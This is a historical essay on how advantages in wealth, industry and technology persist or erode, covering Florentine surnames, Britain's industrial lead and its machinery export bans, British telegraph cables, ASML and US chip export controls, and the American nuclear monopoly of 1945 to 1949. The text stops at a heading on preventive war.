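Evidence that rich families stay rich for centuries might seem to make the same point. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compared a 1427 tax census of Florence with the city's tax records from 2011. Barone and Mocetti could not trace family trees over six centuries, so they relied on surnames. They estimated what people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, then tested whether those figures predicted the earnings and property of people with the same surname in 2011. The match covered about 800 surnames and 52,000 modern taxpayers.

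The estimated elasticity for earnings is about 0.04, so ancestors who earned 10% more have descendants who earn about 0.4% more. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than those whose ancestors were at the 10th, and the equivalent gap in property wealth is 12%. These differences are small, but standard estimates of mobility predict almost none. If half of any advantage passes from parent to child, practically nothing remains after nineteen or twenty generations.

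Sharing a surname does not prove descent, and families who died out or left Florence are missing from the modern records. When Barone and Mocetti assumed that the missing families had kept no advantage, the earnings elasticity fell to 0.016, only weakly distinguishable from zero. They also randomly shuffled the modern surnames a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Some persistence is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

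Family status can also survive the fall of a regime. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that elite families in China kept their status after the Ming dynasty collapsed in the seventeenth century, even though the regions that suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. Families more exposed to the violence seem to have put more effort into preparing their sons for the civil service examinations.

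None of this amounts to lasting concentration of power. A Florentine who earns 5% more because of an ancestor in 1427 has no special say in how Florence is run, and the sons of China's elite families had to pass examinations to gain office under the new dynasty. Each generation has to turn money, schooling and contacts into success again and loses some of the advantage, whereas a hereditary seat passes on intact. Of 165 families who sat in Venice's Great Council just before the closure, only 36 dropped out between 1323 and 1500.

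Political control was far more complete than family advantage, but it depended on the regime's survival. The Venetian nobles lost their right to govern when the Council ended in 1797, though some of them were still rich, whereas China's elite families kept their status after the Ming state fell.

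## Britain's industrial lead, 1770–1914

By the late eighteenth century, Britain had machines for spinning cotton, producing steam power and refining iron that no other country could match. Parliament made it a crime to export many of them or to recruit the workers who understood them for jobs abroad. Sytsma counts Britain's lead among those lost as the technology spread, despite active efforts to preserve them. By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more goods than Britain, but Britain continued to rule India until 1947.

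### The size of the lead

In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton, and James Watt patented an improved steam engine. In the 1780s British ironmasters developed puddling, a way of refining iron with coal instead of scarce charcoal. Most accounts of what followed rely on estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The figures below, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, are percentages of world manufacturing output.

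| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Bairoch counted hand spinners and weavers as well as factories, which lowers Britain's share of world output in 1860 to a fifth. In the industries that used the new technology, Britain made about two-thirds of the world's output in the 1850s, with about 2% of the world's people. On Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Britain stood at 64 in 1860, Belgium at 28 and the United States at 21.

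Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which prints this index, warns that the data are "far from perfect". Other estimates differ widely. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives Britain 31.8% of world manufacturing in 1870, far above Bairoch's highest figure for Britain. That table has no separate entry for China, so much of the difference probably comes from how Asian handwork is counted. Both series put the United States ahead of Britain by the early twentieth century, and this ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

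Britain was also far ahead in iron and coal. In the late 1810s its iron technology was perhaps 35 years ahead of France's. In the early 1820s it mined about fifteen times as much coal as either France or Germany, according to the Modern History Sourcebook.

### The bans on workers and machines

Parliament banned the export of knitting machines for stockings in 1696. In 1719 it made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, after the financier John Law had recruited a large group of British workers for France. Later acts extended the export ban to textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery. By the Napoleonic Wars, a skilled worker who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and his recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone caught exporting a banned machine forfeited it, paid a £200 fine and went to prison for a year.

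These laws frightened some recruiters, but *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from government records that they became less and less enforceable. An official at a busy port could not easily tell a skilled spinner from a farm labourer. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's machines, sailed for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent, he had built working copies from memory in Rhode Island. The emigration ban did not apply to visitors such as Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant who toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised how their power looms worked. He and the mechanic Paul Moody had built a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814.

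Smugglers took machines across the Channel in fishing boats, often in pieces that officers could not identify as parts of a banned machine. They could even insure themselves against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research. The government also undermined the ban by granting exemptions. Watt's firm regularly exported steam engines during the wars with France.

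Some British owners also helped foreigners. In 1817 the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured Cyfarthfa in South Wales, the largest ironworks in Britain, as a guest of its owners, the Crawshay family. From 1820 about fifty British workers, most of them puddlers, joined him at a new works in central France. When George Crawshay saw how closely Dufaud's products resembled his own, he said, "You stole it from us." But Crawshay had married Dufaud's daughter in 1818, and the families became business partners. Many individual Britons could earn more by sharing Britain's industrial lead, even though the country as a whole had an interest in keeping it.

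### Why Britain gave up

Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines. The responsible ministry, the Board of Trade, could license exceptions. Between 1825 and 1843 it received 2,098 applications and refused about a tenth. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep the ban because it denied their foreign competitors good equipment, while machine makers wanted to sell to those competitors.

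William Gladstone, then president of the Board of Trade, introduced the bill that repealed the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Part of his case, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, was that repeal would help foreign manufacturers very little. He said that machines made abroad cost 20 to 30% more than British ones, but that foreigners who bought British machines legally would save only 5 to 10% after paying for carriage and import duty. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so repeal would cut a foreign manufacturer's costs by at most half of one per cent.

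Gladstone was arguing for his own bill and had reason to make the ban look useless, but his figures suggest that it had once had some effect. Before foreigners could build good machines, they had paid smugglers about 50% more than British manufacturers paid. The high price also made it worthwhile for them to learn to build their own. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had just placed his orders in Belgium because of the ban.

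One opponent of repeal proposed that machine makers should give the government a list of everything they built, so officials could trace each machine. In the House of Lords, the Earl of Stanhope protested that Britain was giving foreigners an advantage it "ought to retain for its own manufactures", as Hansard records. Stanhope also objected that ministers said repeal would change little, because machines already left the country freely, yet promised machine makers a large new trade.

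### When others passed Britain

On Bairoch's figures, the United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and in manufacturing output per head between 1900 and 1913. In 1913, his index of output per head was 126 for the United States, 115 for Britain and 85 for Germany. Germany had a larger population than Britain, though, and Modern History Sourcebook puts its share of world manufacturing that year slightly higher, at 15.7% against 14.0%.

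Britain fell behind first in the newer industries. The United States was making more steel than Britain by 1890, and Germany passed Britain a few years later. William Perkin discovered the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but German firms came to dominate the dye industry. German and American firms led in electrical equipment. Britain kept its lead longer in older industries. It was still the largest exporter of cotton cloth in 1914. It also mined more coal than Germany throughout the period, although German output rose from about a quarter of Britain's in the early 1860s to two-thirds in the early 1900s.

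The United States therefore took about twenty years to copy a single spinning machine and well over a century to match Britain's national output. Much of the difference comes from how little industry it had at the start. Even so, a country that can build one good copy may need decades to train enough workers, supply enough coal and find enough customers to use the technology everywhere.

### Why only some followers caught up

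Much of the knowledge was workers' manual skill. In the late 1820s Dufaud told a French government inquiry that his French puddlers, who had started in their twenties, used more fuel and wasted more iron than British workers who had learned as children. He expected the sons of his French workers to be as good as the British. If he was right, this skill took about a generation to spread, however quickly the equipment arrived.

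Money was less of an obstacle in western Europe, where British investors and contractors financed and built industries that would later compete with Britain's own. The greater threat there was cheap British goods, which could ruin a new mill before its workers gained experience. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) tested this using the Napoleonic Wars, when blockades made trade with Britain much harder in some parts of the French Empire than in others. The better-protected regions added more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity. They still had more of it decades after the protection ended, and their spinning firms were more productive.

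This is good evidence that a follower can benefit from temporary protection, but it covers only one industry and doesn't show that tariffs determined which countries industrialised. The economic historian Robert Allen describes a package of policies common among nineteenth-century followers: tariffs, railways, banks and mass schooling. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, call the research on what such policies achieved "thin, but growing".

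Japan industrialised without high tariffs because treaties with Western powers had forced it to open its markets in 1858. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that Japan's advantage was having technical knowledge written in Japanese. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

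Japanese translators had no words for much of what the books described. In the 1850s, the adviser to Japan's first modern mill could read an English text on cotton spinning only after it had been translated into Dutch, which took a year. The government set up an institute to produce dictionaries and agree on new terms. One translator, for example, made a word for "telegraph" by combining the characters for "electric" and "message". About three-quarters of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the state. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that others could paraphrase and sell. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

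Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896. Most of the major reforms that followed the 1868 change of government were complete by 1875, so they don't easily explain a surge that began almost a decade later. Juhász and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents, to estimate how much the industry could learn from British technology. Exports grew about 12 percentage points faster per year in industries that scored one standard deviation higher. This pattern appeared in Japan only after technical books became available in Japanese, and it did not appear, on average, in countries without technical books in their own languages.

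The comparison between industries is the strongest part of the argument, because a reform that helped every industry equally could not explain the differences between them. But better banks or railways might have helped the steam-using industries most, and Japan is the only country in the study that acquired its technical books so suddenly. Juhász and colleagues claim only that access to such knowledge may have been necessary but was not sufficient. By 1910 Japan's modern textile mills produced almost as much per unit of capital as British mills, but the country as a whole had not caught up with Britain. It still made only one or two per cent of the world's manufactured goods.

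### Ding's argument about diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses Britain's rise and decline to argue that writers on great powers pay too much attention to inventors. He thinks a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most parts of the economy, matters more than the few new, fast-growing industries that a country dominates to rise in the theory he opposes. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of Ding's 2024 book, explains that, in his view, the largest gains go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely.

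Spreading a technology takes many competent engineers, whereas a breakthrough may need only a few brilliant ones. Ding credits Britain's early success to institutions that trained large numbers of mechanics and connected them with scientists and businessmen. Some of these institutions simply held evening lectures. Later, the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Germany had better chemists and a stronger chemical industry, but its overall productivity did not catch up with America's. Ding expects a technology to take decades to spread, so a country could lose its position to a rival while still producing most of the famous inventions.

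The most serious objection is that a country's size may explain as much as diffusion. David Kang raises it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a symposium on Ding's book. He argues that Japan was unlikely to overtake the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, however well it used computers, because it had far fewer people. The same reasoning applies to Britain's decline. In 1900 the United States' output per head was only 69% of Britain's on Bairoch's index, but it already made more in total because it had nearly twice as many people.

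Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as the size of the economy, and that Japan came close enough on both to be a real challenger. His theory also fits the years after 1900 better, since a larger population cannot explain why the United States passed Britain in output per head by 1913. Size and diffusion probably both helped the United States overtake Britain. If so, a small leader may lose first place to a much larger follower well before the follower uses the technology as thoroughly as the leader does.

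### India: power that outlasted the lead

British rule in India began before the industrial lead. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, won control of Bengal in 1757, twelve years before Arkwright's patent. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Bengal's taxes helped pay for further conquests. Industry later made the territory easier to hold by providing steamships, railways, the telegraph and better weapons. It also gave British manufacturers a strong interest in Indian markets. The British government took over from the Company in 1858, after suppressing a large rebellion.

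India had been a major world exporter of cotton cloth. On Bairoch's index, its industrial output per head fell from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913, as factory-made goods displaced hand spinners and weavers. British rule cannot be the whole explanation, because China's output per head also fell, from 8 to 3, and Britain did not govern China.

Indian manufacturers could get the machines, but they had no government of their own to support them. The Board of Trade usually licensed exports to India even before 1843, because it didn't expect competition from there, and Indian investors were opening cotton mills in Bombay by the 1850s. In 1882 the colonial government abolished its import duties on cotton goods after Lancashire manufacturers campaigned against them. When it brought duties back in the 1890s to raise revenue, it also taxed cloth from Indian mills so that the duties wouldn't protect them.

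Like India, Japan had little control over its tariffs, but its government could choose to spend heavily on translators, dictionaries and schools. Very few technical books existed in Hindi or Arabic in 1870. Language explains only part of the difference between India and Japan, since many educated Indians read English.

Britain kept India for about half a century after losing its lead in manufacturing to the United States. As in Spanish America, an administration, an army and a tax system kept foreign rule going after the original advantage had shrunk, and Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost. British rule ended in 1947, when India was still far behind Britain in industry. It ended after decades of mass campaigns for independence and a world war that left Britain exhausted and owing India more than a billion pounds.

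## Control of a bottleneck: telegraph cables and chip-making machines

A bottleneck is a scarce input or route that others need and few actors control. It is much harder to copy than a machine design. Britain could not keep its spinning machines to itself because a worker like Samuel Slater could memorize the design and take it abroad. But British firms still owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables while American and German manufacturers were catching up with Britain's. Today the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the smallest features on computer chips.

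### Britain's cable network

The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in 1866, and within a decade British companies had linked London to India, East Asia, Australia and South America. Daniel Headrick's chapter *Radio Versus Cable*, which draws on his book *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), reports that in 1908 British firms owned 56.2% of the world's undersea cables, American firms 19.5% and French firms 9.4%. The historian Jorma Ahvenainen puts the British share at about 80% until the First World War. The two historians may differ on how to count companies that were foreign mainly in name. For example, British firms controlled the American company that operated the American cable across the Pacific.

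Two American companies owned the most heavily used cables on the North Atlantic, the busiest route. But many foreign-owned cables passed through Britain or its colonies, where British officials could read the traffic.

A rival network was expensive to build. A single transatlantic cable cost about $7 million in the early twentieth century. Its copper core needed a coating of gutta-percha, a tree latex from Southeast Asia that survived for decades in cold seawater. British merchants in Singapore dominated the gutta-percha trade. Laying and repairing cables took specialised ships, and British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 in 1896. Signals faded with distance, so long routes needed relay stations on land, and Britain held many of the best islands and ports for them. Outside British territory, a company needed the local government's permission to bring its cable ashore, and British firms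 had often secured exclusive landing rights first, as they did along much of the Brazilian coast.

Britain's control of the cables did not depend on secret knowledge. Germany had its own undersea cable factory by 1899, and both France and Germany tried to build independent networks around that time. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless, because the cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war. In 1921, British companies still owned about 44% of the world's cable (over 130,000 of 298,000 nautical miles), according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*.

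### Cutting and listening

Britain first used the network against other countries during the Boer War of 1899–1902, when it censored and blocked foreign telegrams. It also made sure that nobody could easily do the same to Britain. In 1911 a government defence committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the country.

Germany was far more exposed. On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain entered the First World War, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. The Allies later captured 20,000 nautical miles of German cable, according to *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*, and used some of it themselves. A British ship diverted one German line from New York to Halifax, Canada, and France took over another.

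The German government then had to send its overseas messages by radio or over other countries' cables, and Britain could intercept both. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, and promised to help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the offer over an American diplomatic line that President Wilson's government had let Germany use for peace talks. The line ran through Britain, where naval codebreakers read the telegram. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war a month later, although German submarine attacks on American ships were also a major cause.

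*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states get this kind of power. Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because it is cheaper to connect to a hub that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Britain did both to Germany. Farrell and Newman mainly use modern examples, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained data on terrorist financing from SWIFT and later helped get Iranian banks cut off from it.

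Under the theory, a state also needs legal authority over a hub, and institutions that can make use of it, to gain power from it. This condition explains why some owners of hubs have little power. A company that owns a hub can charge high prices, but its government usually decides whether to turn the hub against a foreign country.

### How radio got round the cables

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor whose company was based in Britain, opened the first transatlantic radio stations in 1907. Early long-distance radio used very long waves, which required enormous aerials. One French station had 16 towers, each nearly as tall as the Eiffel Tower, and used as much electricity as a small town. A pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, so radio was only somewhat cheaper than cable, and it was less reliable.

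Radio grew after the war because the cables were full and building a station took less time than laying a cable. By 1923 the Radio Corporation of America had 30% of North Atlantic traffic and 50% of Pacific traffic. France invested heavily in radio to avoid British cables, while the British government, short of money and already connected to its empire, hesitated. In 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of long-distance transmitters and France had 3,150, compared with 700 for the whole British Empire. Headrick concludes that Britain's predominance in world telecommunications had vanished.

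Shortwave radio then ruined the cable business. Marconi's tests in 1924 showed that shortwave could reach Australia from England with transmitters that cost a twentieth as much as long-wave stations and used a fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office charged fourpence a word to send a message to Australia by shortwave, a twelfth of the cable price. Within six months, its service had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia. The largest British cable group announced that it would shut down, and the government merged it with the radio services so that radio revenue could pay for the cables.

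The government wanted the cables because anyone could listen to a radio signal. It spent an estimated $2.5 million a year preserving them, including lines that hardly anyone used. In September 1939, Britain again cut German cables, this time from Emden to Lisbon and New York, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*. During the war, the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio messages, while Britain's cable traffic stayed secret.

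Britain's dominance of long-distance communication therefore lasted about fifty years, from the 1870s to the early 1920s. Rivals never matched its cable network but bypassed it with a different technology, which took away Britain's commercial position sooner than its military advantage.

### Why ASML is hard to copy

Chipmakers use lithography to project a pattern of circuits onto a silicon wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, which allow more powerful and efficient chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, and the best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light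 by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser.

ASML began working on EUV in the late 1990s, and the first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography market, never sold a commercial EUV machine. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers, respectively, and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. Anyone copying the machine therefore has to match the work of several other companies that have spent decades on their own parts.

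Some of the knowledge is also tacit: people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Georges Dufaud found this with his ironworkers, and it is still true of engineers who align mirrors or keep a machine running in a factory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Hiring people who know the technology still helps, as it did when Slater reached America, but with EUV far more work remains after they are hired.

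Buyers also depend on ASML for spare parts and repairs after the sale, so a government that controls servicing can affect machines sold years ago. Britain, by contrast, had no control over spinning machines once they had left the country.

### Export controls from 2019 to 2026

American components and an alliance with the Netherlands give the United States influence over the EUV bottleneck, though it doesn't own it. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In 2020 the United States stopped chip factories worldwide from using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own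 controls, which covered ASML's better immersion DUV machines.

ASML continued to sell less advanced machines to China, which provided about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The controls on AI chips were less steady. Nvidia, the leading American designer of these chips, made weaker versions for China, and successive US governments banned some of them and then allowed others. By late 2026 the US government was deciding case by case whether to license the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Lawfare, argued that no policy could allow such sales and still protect national security, and called for a ban on all AI chip exports to China.

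Chips are also much easier to smuggle than lithography machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them by renting computing power in foreign data centres.

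Three bills would close some of these gaps. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them, but a smuggling scandal that autumn strengthened their supporters. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

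- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and would also cover remote access to chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chip-making machines with American ones. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned this servicing altogether.

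The Dutch government objects strongly to the MATCH Act, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten called "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The paper belongs to China's ruling party and has an interest in publicising the quarrel, but European sources describe the same dispute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) writes that European governments don't share the American interest in undermining China's AI sector, since competition from Chinese developers benefits Europe. Britain could cut Germany's cables in 1914 without asking anyone, but the United States has to persuade or threaten the allies who control the EUV supply chain, and those allies bear most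 of the cost.

### Do controls drive rivals to build substitutes?

ASML argues that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own development of chip-making equipment, as the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose sales under the new law. Gladstone made a similar argument against Britain's ban on machinery exports.

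Huawei's behaviour is some evidence that export controls push their targets to develop alternatives. The company relied on a Taiwanese manufacturer for its best chips until the controls of 2020. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei now funds Chinese lithography suppliers and is pushing for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to use their machines in its factories. But the Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, before any of these controls, so it would probably have paid for some of this work anyway.

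SMIC has also partly worked around its lack of EUV machines by using older DUV machines to print fine patterns, exposing the same layer several times. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip made this way, which was more advanced than many American officials had expected. The extra steps slow production, raise its cost, and cause more defects, which are a bigger problem for large AI chips than for small phone chips.

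China has made faster progress on DUV machines than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate that China would produce immersion DUV machines commercially in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. A month later, The Straits Times reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for 2026. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this more cautiously as a step towards limited commercial use. The forecast could still be right if the machines prove too slow or unreliable for large-scale production. Stanciuc reports that China's flagship machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, so its makers had apparently not developed their own version of one of the hardest parts to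 make.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. The light source is only one part of the machine, and this prototype performed far below commercial requirements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless.

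The hardware gap is therefore much longer than the gap between AI models, where Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. These shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and may under-represent secretive Chinese operators. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

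A country under pressure can also use a bottleneck of its own. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed to make powerful magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export several of them, and some car factories in the United States and Europe soon had to stop work. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year under a truce in which the United States suspended some of its own restrictions. Reiners thinks China might retaliate against the Netherlands in the same way if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China.

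China's hold on rare earths could weaken in the same way as ASML's position. In 2010 China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan responded by investing in an Australian mining company, building stockpiles and finding ways to use less of the metals. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took more than a decade.

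## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could threaten to destroy a rival's cities with atomic bombs, and no rival could reply in kind. This power differed from control of a bottleneck, which lets a government withhold something others need. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

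The United States never tried to dominate the world with its nuclear monopoly, and during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. American leaders did not want another war, and for most of the period they lacked the means to win one quickly.

### A small arsenal

The US Department of Energy (1993) declassified the official count of American bombs. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers. The official count is probably more reliable, but both show that there were few bombs until 1948.

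| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Higher estimate | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

These bombs were not ready to use. In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one. The armed forces had no assembly team of their own in 1947. When tension rose over Berlin in March 1948, the only team was in the Pacific preparing for tests. Only one bomber group, based in New Mexico, had aircraft modified to carry atomic bombs. In January 1948 the Air Force had six crews trained to drop them.

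Few of the people planning a war knew how small the stockpile was. A study from early 1946 called for 196 bombs to devastate 20 Soviet cities, but the country had no more than nine. When General Curtis LeMay asked about the stockpile's size in 1947, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said he forced himself to forget the numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) records that Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. President Truman learned the true number in 1947, and American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes a witness who remembered him looking "grim and gray". Military planners that year thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

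The shortage of atomic bombs was partly a choice. The United States demobilised quickly after the war, and officials saw little point in stockpiling a design they considered obsolete. Technical trouble at the reactor site that made plutonium also slowed production. After better designs passed their tests in 1948 and the Berlin crisis made the need for bombs seem urgent, the stockpile more than tripled in a year, and it reached 841 in 1952. A government set on domination in 1945 could probably have built more bombs sooner, though not hundreds immediately.

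### How the Soviet Union caught up

American forecasts of how long another country would need to build a bomb varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, warned that a country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty, because he thought it was short of high-grade uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had been quietly buying up around the world. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and a war plan from 1948 assumed the Soviets would still have no bomb in 1952.

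Groves had overestimated how much a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet Union. Soviet troops found more than a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union then opened mines in territory it occupied and used its own lower-grade ore.

Spies also helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In February 1945 he told the Soviets that plutonium would not work in the simplest type of bomb. Plutonium releases too many stray neutrons, so explosives have to crush it inwards from all sides. In June he handed over a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its dimensions. Ted Hall, a younger physicist at the laboratory, supplied much of the same information without knowing about Fuchs. Soviet officials feared that the Americans were feeding them false designs, and having two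 sources let them check one against the other.

The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so espionage saved them perhaps two or three years. They still had to build the reactors and produce the plutonium themselves. But American production was accelerating, so a longer monopoly would have been valuable to the United States, which had 170 bombs in 1949 and 438 in 1951.

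Hall said he acted because he thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. He was nineteen when he first contacted Soviet agents, and he never faced trial. In a project that needed so many people, one person who disliked the idea of a monopoly could help end it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States conditionally offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his representative, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and all other operations that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those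 it had.

The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy all atomic weapons before agreeing on how to check compliance. Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to detect cheating. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's version. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

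Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer would have worked. Baruch had toughened an earlier American draft by adding the punishments and the limit on the veto, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before he saw any plan, and he was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. The plan failed because neither government trusted the other enough. Practical difficulty played little part, since the United States could easily have dismantled nine bombs.

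### Arguments for preventive war

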